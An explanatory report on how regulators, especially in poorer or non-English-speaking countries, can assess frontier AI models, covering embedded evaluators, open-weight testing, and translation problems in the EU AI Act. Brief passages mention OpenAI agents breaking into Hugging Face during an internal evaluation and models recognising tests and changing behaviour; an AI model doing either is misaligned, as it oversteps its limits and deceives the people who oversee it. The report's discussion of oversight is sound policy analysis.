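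Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. The offer doesn't show that ENISA tested the model, and ENISA's main interest would be in defending European networks. These reports don't name any government that a company turned down. Other governments may have been refused or may never have asked.

Personal and diplomatic ties seem to matter a great deal. CEPA attributes the British institute's access partly to its hiring from leading laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust. Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries, also supports its partnership with the American government. An institute in Nairobi or Brasília could hire excellent engineers and still lack these ties.

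The American government increasingly influences who can use a model, and when. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

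The withdrawal shows regulators elsewhere that access to a model can be interrupted. An evaluator halfway through testing either model could have lost access for 19 days because of a decision in Washington. A hospital with a service built on one of them would have faced the same interruption, and its own country's regulator could have done nothing about it.

The American tests may not help foreign regulators much either. CEPA reports that since June the United States has run a classified benchmarking process alongside its ordinary evaluations. The US government might share the results with close allies, but a consumer authority in the Andes probably wouldn't see them. At most, it could learn that a model had gone through the process and that the company then released it.

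Pre-release testing also comes too late for some failures. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, before any opportunity for outside review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this timing is to be expected, because a company often uses a model internally long before selling it. The danger may also depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model, and a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo concludes that outsiders need to work inside the company during development.

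### Private assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators do this, and agreements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to publish conclusions that others can use.

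Six researchers from METR now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access") (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

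OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject.

| Company | Assessor | Location | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Berkeley | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | London | Testing models and their safeguards, and assessing alignment |
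| Anthropic | SecureBio | Boston area | Evaluation; the organisation specialises in biological risks |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | London | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Berkeley | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | San Francisco | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
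| OpenAI | Goodfire | San Francisco | Study of models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

All of these organisations work from the United States or London, partly because the assessors have to be where the developers are. So the new arrangements give the deepest access to the places that already had the most expertise.

METR's work at OpenAI examines reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers or actions and receives rewards for the better ones. METR can sample versions of the model saved at different points in the training run, read records of what the model did, and choose which problems to pursue. The New York Times said the British institute did not receive this kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit, may now know more about how some leading models developed than the best-funded government institute does.

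Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo's published terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), limit what Apollo can report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

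That last right helps distant readers. A regulator in Hanoi will never see the missing evidence, but the report should at least show where it is missing. Without such notes, the regulator could not tell whether an assessor had looked into a matter and found nothing or had never been able to look.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, so even a restricted pilot is an improvement, but the company could end it.

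Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, and no settled way to pay them. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. A regulator that relies on an assessor's findings should ask who paid for the work, although financial ties don't show that the findings are wrong.

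The assignments also leave out most of what the Andean authority wants to know. They concentrate on deception, loss of control, biological risks and the company's own safeguards. The announced subjects include neither medical advice in Quechua nor performance in any other language. If METR discovered that OpenAI's monitoring had failed during training, that would matter to everyone, but the authority would still not know how the finished product answers a farmer's question about antibiotics.

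### What open-weight models allow

An institute that has a model's weights can do much of this work without anyone's consent. It has full white-box access, without the filters or usage limits of a product, and nobody can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded.

The open-weight models available for this are no longer far behind the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyberattack tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* notes that DeepSeek itself estimated V4 to be 3 to 6 months behind the leading models overall.

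An institute in Nairobi could therefore learn roughly what kinds of attack closed models from a few months earlier made possible, but it could not assume that those models had the same weaknesses as the ones it tested. Two models with equal scores may have different training data and safeguards, so a hidden fault in one is weak evidence that the other has it.

The largest models also need expensive hardware. An authority could rent it for a few weeks, or test a smaller model that runs on an ordinary server. The smaller model may be more relevant if local companies use it. Chatham House cites an investment firm's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. If companies in Latin America and Africa make similar choices, regulators there can inspect many of the models in use more thoroughly than they could inspect ChatGPT.

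Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and weaken its safeguards, so a good test result for the original does not cover the versions that other companies adapt and sell. If the company that adapted the model is small or hard to find, the regulator may also have no developer to question.

### Which steps an authority can do alone

Different kinds of authority can do different amounts of the work themselves, from reading the safety report to questioning the developer. In the table, each kind can generally also do what the kinds listed above it can.

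| Kind of body | Can do alone | Can do only on open-weight models | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer authority with no AI specialists | Read the report; test a released product's answers; interpret them for local use; question the company where the law allows | Little, unless it hires engineers | Whether the developer's methods were sound, and all tests for severe risks |
| National institute without early access | Judge the published methods; test released products in depth | Study a model's internals, retrain it, and test it without the company's filters | Results for unreleased closed models |
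| Institute with early access, such as Britain's | Test some closed models before release, while the companies agree | Examine a model without depending on its developer | How companies train closed models and use them internally |
| Regulator with compulsory powers, such as the EU's | Demand documents, and access where necessary | Tests that its staff cannot arrange quickly enough through a formal request | Whether the developer has disclosed everything relevant |

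The Andean authority can do a useful part of the testing with fairly ordinary skills. It could ask two pharmacists and a Quechua interpreter to write 200 questions about common medicines, enter them into the public product, and have local clinicians grade the answers. If the model recommended a dangerous dose 12 times, the authority would have good reason to act, regardless of the developer's report. Finding no dangerous answers would be less conclusive. If the 200 questions were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

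The authority is weakest at judging the developer's methods. It can check whether the report mentions Quechua and whether the company gives its sample sizes. To decide whether a test of a model's biological weapons risk was convincing, it would need somebody who knows both biology and how models can mislead a tester. It is unlikely to employ such a person, and the few who exist have better-paid offers elsewhere.

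Even without much expertise, a regulator in a large market can ask a developer simple questions and insist on answers, because the company wants to keep selling there. A regulator in a small country has less bargaining power. Knowing which questions to ask still helps, and an official who has seen the model fail in local tests can ask the company about those failures.

### Do most regulators need frontier expertise?

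Most regulators supervise the use of AI in a particular field, not the companies that build the most advanced models. A medicines agency has to decide whether a diagnostic tool is accurate enough for patients, and a bank supervisor has to decide whether a lender treats applicants fairly. These officials need to know medicine or credit far more than how to read a model's activations.

The law often makes the same distinction. Lawfare explains that the EU AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93 apply to companies that provide general-purpose models. Separate EU rules cover organisations that use AI in high-risk areas. National authorities can therefore concentrate on hospitals, employers and banks, and leave most questions about the underlying models to the AI Office.

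People who know a sector can also find faults that frontier AI specialists would miss. A pharmacist in Cusco knows which medicines people there can buy without a prescription and which local remedies react badly with them, while an alignment researcher in Berkeley probably doesn't. A bank supervisor can send a lender's system pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's surname and compare the decisions, without access to the model's internals.

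On this view, a poorer country would be making a mistake if it spent its limited budget on interpretability researchers. It could hire several doctors, lawyers and statisticians for the salary of one leading AI specialist, and they could deal with harms people already experience. The country would also face less competition from Anthropic or the British government for its staff.

The argument is strong for ordinary products whose faults show up in their answers, but weaker where many services rely on the same model. If hospitals, schools and banks all use one system, a fault in it could affect all of them at once, while each regulator would see only a few odd cases in its own field. A developer can also change the model behind a product after the regulator has tested it, and the regulator may not notice unless it repeats the test.

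Sector tests can also mislead if a model recognises them. The British institute is studying whether models do this and change their behaviour. If a medical assistant answered more carefully when a question looked like part of a test, excellent doctors could grade every answer correctly and still misjudge the answers patients would get. The doctors would need someone to tell them about this problem before they could reduce it by using real, anonymised questions.

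A sector regulator therefore probably needs a few people who can follow safety research and recognise a misleading test, even if it never employs a red team. It also needs somebody else to examine the model. A medicines agency in an EU country can turn to the AI Office for this. One in an Andean country has no such body above it, so it would have to rely on what foreign institutes, private assessors and the developers choose to publish.

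## What happens when a regulator has to work from English documents?

Officials who have to work from documents in English probably read less of the material and depend heavily on a few colleagues who read it well. Nobody seems to have measured this among AI regulators, and there appears to be no published survey of how long regulators in countries such as Peru, Vietnam or Mozambique take to read a safety report, or what they leave unread.

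The closest evidence is a passage in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It records warnings from African and Latin American participants that models trained mostly in English would push their cultures further aside. The warnings were not about the participants' own difficulties with English documents.

The effects on regulators therefore have to be inferred from how they do their jobs and from examples. The best examples come from the European Union, because it publishes each law in 24 languages and anyone can compare the versions. It also has a large translation service, so a problem that occurs there is likely to be worse for an authority without translators.

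### Fewer readers and later readers

An authority would not necessarily avoid English-language reports by turning to a Chinese supplier, since DeepSeek publishes its technical reports in English too.

If a report runs to 200 pages and a fluent specialist reads ten pages an hour, the specialist needs 20 hours to read it. An official who reads half as fast in English needs 40 hours, a full working week, for one document about one model. These speeds are invented, but an official with other duties would probably read the summary and skip the appendices, which often contain the sample sizes and test conditions.

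When only one person at a regulator reads English easily, that person becomes an intermediary for the rest. This can work well, but their summary determines which questions the regulator asks, and nobody else is likely to notice if it contains a mistake. When that person leaves, the regulator may have to start again.

Published summaries can also be out of date. The Basque Government's *Código de buenas prácticas de inteligencia artificial de uso general* (2025) explains the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in Spanish. It is dated 1 September 2025 but describes the code as a proposal awaiting approval, although the European Commission had endorsed the final version a month earlier.

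Waiting for a full translation avoids some of these risks but takes time. Regulators don't face this wait with binding EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act, appeared in all 24 official languages on 24 July 2026. While a law is being prepared, however, documents can still be written in English first. A German-language note about the same amendment, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (Council of the EU, 2026), is marked "(OR. en)", meaning that the original is in English.

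Nobody provides a translation service for safety reports or research papers. A regulator that commissions its own translation may wait weeks, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Commenting on drafts in a second language

Writing in English is harder than reading it, so language probably affects who takes part in consultations more than who can read the documents. The EU's code of practice is a good test case because the drafting process was unusually open and the drafts came out in English. The European Commission held the opening meeting online in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, whom it divided into four working groups. International observers could follow the process and comment, so an Andean authority could in principle have taken part.

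The European Commission published the first draft on Thursday 14 November 2024, and the working groups began discussing it the following Monday, according to a copy of the announcement on theinternetofthings.eu. That was too little time for an organisation that needed a translation, though a fluent reader with a free weekend could manage it.

The European Commission published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March, and the chairs invited written comments by 30 March, 19 days later. They also offered a website, two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer to make the draft easier to follow. An agency that spent one week translating the draft and another getting its reply approved would have had five days left to consider the content.

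The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the final text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. These totals don't show how many took part in a second language, or how many gave up. Some small English-speaking organisations must also have found the deadlines impossible to meet.

Technical standards raise the same problem over a longer period. Companies can use standards to show that a high-risk AI system complies with the AI Act, so the committees that write them settle much of what the law requires in practice. European standards have official versions in English, French and German, and national standards bodies translate them into other languages. A Latvian or Portuguese specialist who can't follow the drafting will first see the text when it is too late to change it.

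The 2026 amendment says that late standards, among other things, made compliance more burdensome than the EU had expected. It does not mention language as a cause. More translation during drafting would let more people contribute, but could delay the standards further.

### Borrowed lists of harms

An official who learns about AI safety from English sources also learns from them which harms to look for. The AI Act borrows in a similar way in Recital 110, an introductory paragraph that explains the law without creating duties. It refers to risks identified by "international approaches", including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy.

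An authority in Lima could save a great deal of work by adopting this list, because specialists have already thought hard about these dangers. But the list does not prompt anyone to check whether a model behaves differently in a country's smaller languages. Dangerous medical advice in Quechua could count as a harm to public health, which the recital also mentions, but an official who used the list as a checklist might never test for it.

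### The AI Act's rule on language

From 2 December 2027 some companies will have to supply documents in a language that EU regulators can read. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority that gives its reasons can ask the provider of a high-risk AI system for everything needed to show that the system complies. The provider must supply this "in a language which can be easily understood by the authority". Each member state specifies which official EU language to use.

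The rule starts on that date for the high-risk uses the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. There is no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

The rule should make these documents much easier for the authority to read, and it makes the company pay for the translation. But the authority has to know enough to make a reasoned request. And because the company supplies the translation, the authority may still need someone who can compare it with the original. A member state could even choose English, which would save companies money but leave its officials still having to read the documents in English.

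Article 21(2) of the EU AI Act gives authorities access to the records that a high-risk system generates automatically, but it does not specify a language for those records (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*).

Article 21 does not cover general-purpose models as such. A Slovenian authority could therefore receive the documents for a recruitment tool in Slovene, while the safety report on the model inside the tool remained in English.

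### When one word means both "safety" and "security"

English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" to mean that a model does not cause harm, and "security" to mean that outsiders can't steal it or tamper with it. German *Sicherheit*, French *sécurité*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either.

The table compares phrases from recitals 110 and 114 of the AI Act. The first three English phrases come from *Recital 110* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the translations come from the official German and French texts, both published by the Council of the EU (2024).

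| English | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| public health and safety | öffentliche Gesundheit und Sicherheit | la santé et la sécurité publiques |
| public and economic security | öffentliche und wirtschaftliche Sicherheit | la sécurité publique et la sécurité économique |
| model security | Modellsicherheit | la sécurité du modèle |
| alignment with human intent | Ausrichtung auf menschliche Absicht | alignement sur l'intention humaine |
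| adversarial testing | Angriffstests | essais contradictoires |

Context makes the meaning clear in the first two rows, but not for "model security". According to the English recital, the risks depend partly on how well the developer protects the model. *Modellsicherheit* and *la sécurité du modèle* can also refer to how safely the model behaves. An official who read the phrase that way could ask the company for its tests of harmful answers but forget to ask who can copy the weights.

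Recital 115 can mislead in the opposite direction. Under the English text, developers should consider the "circumvention of safety measures", which would include jailbreaking. The German text uses *Sicherheitsmaßnahmen* in a sentence about cybersecurity, so a German reader might well think of passwords and firewalls rather than prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse.

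The damage to the AI Act is probably small. Recitals create no duties, and the German and French texts describe the duty to protect a model with the words *Cybersicherheit* and *cybersécurité*, which are unambiguous. All the language versions have equal legal force, so a court can compare them when one is unclear. An authority outside the EU that works from a single translation of a foreign document doesn't have this safeguard.

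Using two different words for safety and security doesn't always help. The Basque summary translates the title of the code's "Safety and Security" chapter as *Seguridad y Protección*, and a Spanish reader can't tell which word refers to guarding the weights. French has a second word, *sûreté*, but it means protection against attacks in aviation and the prevention of accidents in nuclear power.

A definition is more reliable than a translated term. The 2026 amendment explains that the act's original definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for companies to apply, which was a problem in English too. Under the new explanation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only make a product more convenient or efficient do not count. With this definition, a reader can work out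 what the law covers even if the translated term is ambiguous.

### "Alignment", "interpretability" and other terms

The French word for "alignment" looks almost the same. The official German word, *Ausrichtung*, ordinarily means orientation or direction, and it makes sense in the AI Act only because the recital adds "with human intent". German specialists often keep the English word "alignment", so an official who searched for *Ausrichtung* would miss much of what they write. The Chinese term, *duiqi*, literally means "lining up", and people also use it for arranging text on a page.

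"Interpretability" is easy to translate into German (*Interpretierbarkeit*) and French (*interprétabilité*). The usual Chinese term, *kejieshixing*, means roughly "capable of being explained", and it often stands for explainability as well. Interpretability and explainability can lead to very different checks. A bank can write to a customer to explain why it refused a loan without anybody examining the internals of the model that scored the application. If a rule required *kejieshixing* without defining it, the bank might reasonably think the letter was enough.

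Translated terms are sometimes clearer than the English. "Adversarial testing" means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and the German *Angriffstests*, or "attack tests", makes this plain. The French *essais contradictoires* could mislead, because in French legal language *contradictoire* describes a procedure in which both sides can present their case. A lawyer new to AI might picture a test that the company and the authority attend together.

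Inconsistent terms make documents harder to find. Within its first few lines, the European Commission's *Código de buenas prácticas de la IA de finalidad general* translates "general-purpose AI" as AI of *finalidad general*, *propósito general* and *uso general*. Readers will understand all three, but someone who searches a database for one of them could miss documents that use the others.

Mistranslating a legal term can change whom a text applies to. The AI Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system, and "operator" for a wider group that also includes the companies that develop, import or sell it. The German terms are *Betreiber* for deployer and *Akteur* for operator, but *Betreiber* is also the everyday German word for an operator.

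Recital 177 of the German text of the EU AI Act used *Betreiber* ("deployers") where it should have used *Akteure* ("operators"). The passage concerns the 2030 deadline for bringing certain existing systems, including those meant for public authorities, into line with the law. Anyone who read only the German would have concluded that the organisations using these systems had to act, and might have overlooked the suppliers. Specialist lawyers check the EU's translations before publication, but they missed this error, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) printed a correction the year after the act appeared.

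### Has machine translation removed the problem?

An official in Hanoi can now give a safety report to a chat assistant, get a Vietnamese translation within minutes and ask questions about it in Vietnamese. If the translation is good, much of the difficulty of reading English documents should disappear. The slow reader's 40 hours would fall to about the 20 a fluent reader needs, and an agency with 19 days to comment on a draft could start on the first day.

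Recent evidence supports much of this argument. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used language models to translate seven English test collections into 11 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Spanish and Thai. They projected that the whole job would cost about $97, or less than half a cent per translated item. A model from a different family rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping the original meaning.

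Al Sahili and colleagues give details for two collections, in which 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the first automatic checks. Repeated attempts fixed all but four. In their trials, some translators returned broken or incomplete text, and some appeared to refuse because a request looked harmful. Across the whole collection, a separate check found that 1.2% of the items were still in English, even though they had passed the format checks.

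Safety reports also describe weapons, hacking and attempts to make models misbehave, so a translation model might refuse to translate the passages an official most needs. The official would notice a paragraph left in English but might miss one that the model had dropped or toned down. Al Sahili and colleagues caught most of their translation failures with software written for the purpose, and someone using an ordinary chat assistant would not have that software.

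The study also doesn't settle the main question about legal and technical documents. It translated short prompts, conversations and mathematics problems, and no bilingual readers confirmed the results. In a law or a long safety report, each defined term must keep the same meaning throughout. The confusion over *Betreiber* shows that a natural-sounding word can still be wrong, and there seems to be no published test of how often current models make that kind of mistake when translating AI rules.

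Cost and confidentiality matter in some offices that use AI to translate documents. Peppin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT needed more tokens, the units of text that companies charge for, to represent the same content in less common scripts. Prices have fallen so far that this should rarely prevent an official from translating a report. Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because an authority may not be free to upload a company's secret documents to a service run by a foreign developer, especially one that competes with the company. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers if it has staff who can set one up.

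#### What readers understood

A study in Hiroshima tested whether people could use machine-translated medicine instructions. In *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages*, Ako, Sugawara and colleagues (2026) put information about three medicines through Google Translate. They then asked 24 native speakers of Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Burmese what each medicine did, what its side effects were and how to take it.

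Readers generally understood the effects of the cough medicine and the anti-nausea drug, and many also understood how to take them. They did much worse on loxoprofen, a painkiller, and nobody identified all of its main effects. Five of seven Indonesian speakers correctly answered that it should be taken "only when symptoms appear", but only one of five Burmese speakers did. Six of the seven Vietnamese speakers chose "other".

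Indonesian speakers rated the translations relatively easy to understand, but they chose wrong answers about the effects and use of the cough and anti-nausea medicines more often than the other groups did. An official who reads a smooth translation of a safety report could similarly overestimate how well they understand it.

The study is too small and indirect to show how often this would happen. Google Translate also translated the questions, so a wrong answer may reflect a badly translated question, and the answer options for loxoprofen may have confused people. No group read a human translation for comparison. The instructions followed the Japanese custom of stating the dose per day, which could mislead a foreign patient even in a perfect translation. Google Translate has probably improved since the test in late 2024, and officials who oversee AI would know more about their subject than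 these readers knew about medicines.

#### Finding the right document

Before officials can translate a document, they have to find it. *Federating AI-related regulations for human therapeutics* (Singh, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built to help medicines regulators keep up with rules on AI. The tool collected 442,437 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the World Health Organization. It removed those that were not in English, too old or plainly irrelevant, then searched the remaining 99,070.

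The tool compares each document with a set of examples and a list of keywords. At first, all 27 examples came from the FDA, and the tool classed 2.8% of the American documents as relevant to AI but only 1.6% of the European ones. After Singh and colleagues added eight European examples and more European terms, the shares rose to 3.4% and 2.4%.

Across the 22,291 EMA documents, that difference means the first version would have missed roughly 180 or ranked them too low. They were all in English. The tool had trouble with them because European regulators describe AI in different terms from American ones, so translating every document into English would not have solved the problem.

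The final figures need some caution. The FDA's share rose as well, so the tool had become more likely to call any document relevant. Singh and colleagues tested it on 127 FDA documents known to be about AI, and it found 72% of them and 95% of the most important ones. The test included no European documents, so nobody knows how many of those the tool still misses. Singh and colleagues also did not measure how many of the documents it selects are irrelevant.

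Singh and colleagues say they have validated their tool only in English and on regulators with similar legal traditions, and they plan to add other languages. The tool filters out documents that aren't in English, which did little harm for the EMA because all its documents have English versions. If the current version covered Peru's medicines agency, it would discard the agency's Spanish documents before analysing them. An official in another country who searched for rules on medical AI could then conclude that Peru had none.

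### What translation cannot supply

A good translation may be nearly all that an official who already understands AI testing needs, but many officials don't have that understanding. A Spanish version of a safety report will include the claim that a model "showed no dangerous capability" in 50 trials, but not the caveats that 50 trials are too few or that the model may have recognised the test. An assistant can explain these points, but the official has to know to ask and then judge whether the explanation is right.

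Translation also cannot replace the personal contacts through which people in the field share much of what they know. Live interpretation can help an official follow a meeting, but the official still needs an invitation, and people tend to share unfinished or embarrassing results with those they already trust.

A company can refuse to let an authority examine a model even when its documents have been translated. Better translation might make this lack of access more noticeable, because officials would understand more clearly what a safety report leaves out.

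Many governments also lack the institutions that would use the translated material. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, cites an index of AI governance in 40 countries, in which high-income countries lead middle-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in their ability to put regulation into practice. In Bangladesh, new regulatory bodies start out with officials on temporary assignment, who may leave soon after learning the subject. Indonesia has still not set up the AI ethics council its national strategy called for.

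The index does not separate the effect of language from that of money. Money and institutions seem to matter more, since Japan and South Korea have both published careful tests of AI models in their own languages. Both countries could pay specialists who read English to do the work in Japanese or Korean. Machine translation would save time for an authority with three officials and no engineers, and the authority would probably do best to spend that time on local tests, where knowing the local language is an advantage.

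## In other sciences, how have language barriers affected local officials and inspectors?

In conservation and medicine, many officials and professionals say that English makes research harder to use, and a few say they have left out relevant work because of it. There is much less evidence that their decisions were worse as a result, and most of these studies can't separate the effects of language from those of money and training. Economic studies of patents and industrial growth separate them better, and suggest that language barriers delay the use of technical knowledge, mainly among people with little money or little reason to pay for translation.

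### What people report

Somewhat like AI regulators, directors of protected areas have to turn research done elsewhere into local decisions. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, contacted 44 national and regional protected areas in Spain. Twenty-four directors replied, and 13 of them (54%) named language as a barrier to using scientific papers in their work.

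This is a small sample. If none of the 20 who didn't answer had trouble with English, the share would be 30%, and if all of them did, it would be 75%. The answers are also opinions, so they don't show how much research the directors missed or whether they managed their land any worse.

A later survey covered 35 countries and territories where English is not an official language. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2023), in *The role of non-English-language science in informing national biodiversity assessments*, questioned 51 people who had played a leading part in writing national biodiversity reports. About a third were academics, and nearly as many worked for national governments. Most read English well, and 72% said that an English research paper was easy or very easy to understand.

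Even so, 24% had struggled to understand English sources while preparing their report, and 8% had trouble finding them. Only 8%, about four people, said they had been unable to cite relevant English work because they found it too hard to understand.

Respondents with weaker English were more likely to report difficulties, as one would expect if language were the cause. But they may also have had less scientific training, which the survey can't rule out as an explanation. Amano and colleagues found that non-academic respondents tended to have weaker English and more trouble with English sources, so a regulator's ordinary staff might struggle more than respondents did overall.

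About 27% thought their report would have been better with more English-language sources. Slightly more said the same about sources in other languages, so part of the problem may have been a lack of time to read. Amano and colleagues also cite a Swiss survey in which only 12% of conservation professionals gave language as a reason for not reading academic journals. The Swiss question was stricter than the Spanish one, because a director can find English a nuisance and still read the papers.

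In medicine, language is one of many barriers that people report. Gameiro, Sousa-Leite and Vermeulen (2019), in *Dissemination, implementation and impact of the ESHRE evidence-based guidelines*, surveyed members of a European society for fertility specialists about its guidelines. The paper lists the lack of translation first among the main barriers to using them. But only 94 of the 658 participants described any barriers, and 28 of their 368 statements were about language. Another 28 were about staff who lacked knowledge or expertise, 26 were about costs to the clinic or health system, and 24 were about the guidelines being too long. Another 54 said there were no barriers.

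Some of the 28 statements were about patients who couldn't read English, not about the professionals. One person could also make several statements, so fewer than 28 people may have raised the subject. But the survey reached only the society's members and followers, and Gameiro and colleagues suspect that other fertility staff in Europe know less English.

### What people do

The sources officials cite are better evidence of their behaviour than their opinions. Amano and colleagues counted the references in 37 national biodiversity reports, each from a different country or territory. On average, 65% of the references were not in English. Non-English references made up more than half of the list in 28 reports and more than three quarters in 15. Among academic books and papers alone, the average was 44%. Much of the other cited material consisted of government reports, theses and similar documents.

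Reports from countries with weaker English cited more work in other languages. The report authors' answers suggest that this was because more of the useful research in those countries was in the local language, rather than because the authors avoided English. When asked why they had cited academic work in other languages, 75% said it was relevant and 26% said it was easy to understand. For example, Colombia's report cites a Spanish-language study of how deforestation affects erosion in the Magdalena River basin. An official would want that study even if every English paper on erosion were perfectly translated.

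The rules for choosing reports also raised the 65% figure. The study included only reports that were available in a language other than English and cited at least one non-English source. This excluded Bangladesh, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka, because all the reports the researchers found from those countries were in English. The average for all countries where English is not an official language is therefore probably lower than 65%. However, the study also had few reports from western Asia and north Africa, where the figure might be higher.

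A survey of veterinarians gives a better idea of whether professionals follow English-language guidance. In 2012 an international group published the RECOVER guidelines, in English, on reviving dogs and cats whose hearts have stopped. *Self-Reported Clinical Practice of Small Animal Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Hagley, Kruppert and colleagues, 2022) asked 930 veterinarians in eight parts of western Europe whether they knew the guidelines and what they did in practice. The questionnaire was available in the respondents' own languages.

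| Region | Respondents | Specialists or specialist trainees | Knew of the guidelines | Followed the advice on basic life support | Followed all the advice assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50 | 4% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| Germany and Austria | 49 | 43% | 71% | 33% | 14% |
| Spain | 77 | 20% | 64% | 13% | 1% |
| UK and Ireland | 288 | 22% | 58% | 22% | 5% |
| Netherlands | 27 | 4% | 33% | 26% | 0% |
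| Portugal | 150 | 0% | 26% | 4% | 0% |
| Switzerland | 159 | 18% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| France | 130 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 0% |

Veterinarians in Italy knew the guidelines best, and those in the Netherlands were well below those in Spain. This suggests that English was not the main obstacle, because otherwise Britain and Ireland should have come first, with the Netherlands close behind, since it has some of Europe's best English speakers. Germany and Austria had the best record in practice, even though the guidelines had no German translation. The Dutch did fairly well on basic life support, at 26%, but that was only seven of 27 people.

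Specialist training seems to matter more. It raised the odds of knowing the guidelines about sixfold after Hagley and colleagues adjusted for region, age and gender, and 43% of the German and Austrian respondents had or were receiving such training. The study did not measure respondents' English, so it cannot show whether language caused the differences between regions. Organisers in each country also recruited veterinarians differently, which may explain some of those differences.

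Hagley and colleagues still suspect that language plays a part, and they cite an experiment with Dutch-speaking psychology students who had studied English for four years. The students recognised the right answers equally well in both languages, but did much worse in English when they had to recall the material unaided. An official might follow an English safety report while reading it, but remember less of it when questioning the company a week later.

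### Whether oversight gets worse

Drug regulators do much of what an AI regulator would have to do, such as assessing companies' technical evidence, inspecting them and ordering recalls of dangerous products. *Identifying and costing common gaps in Central and West Africa pharmaceutical regulation* (Alfonso, N'Jambong and colleagues, 2024) examined ten drug regulators, nine in French-speaking countries and one in Spanish-speaking Equatorial Guinea. The regulators assessed themselves in 2020 and 2021 with a World Health Organization tool that covers 196 points, including whether a regulator has a recall procedure and enough competent staff. All ten were at the lowest two levels of maturity, below the third level, which describes a stable regulator that functions well.

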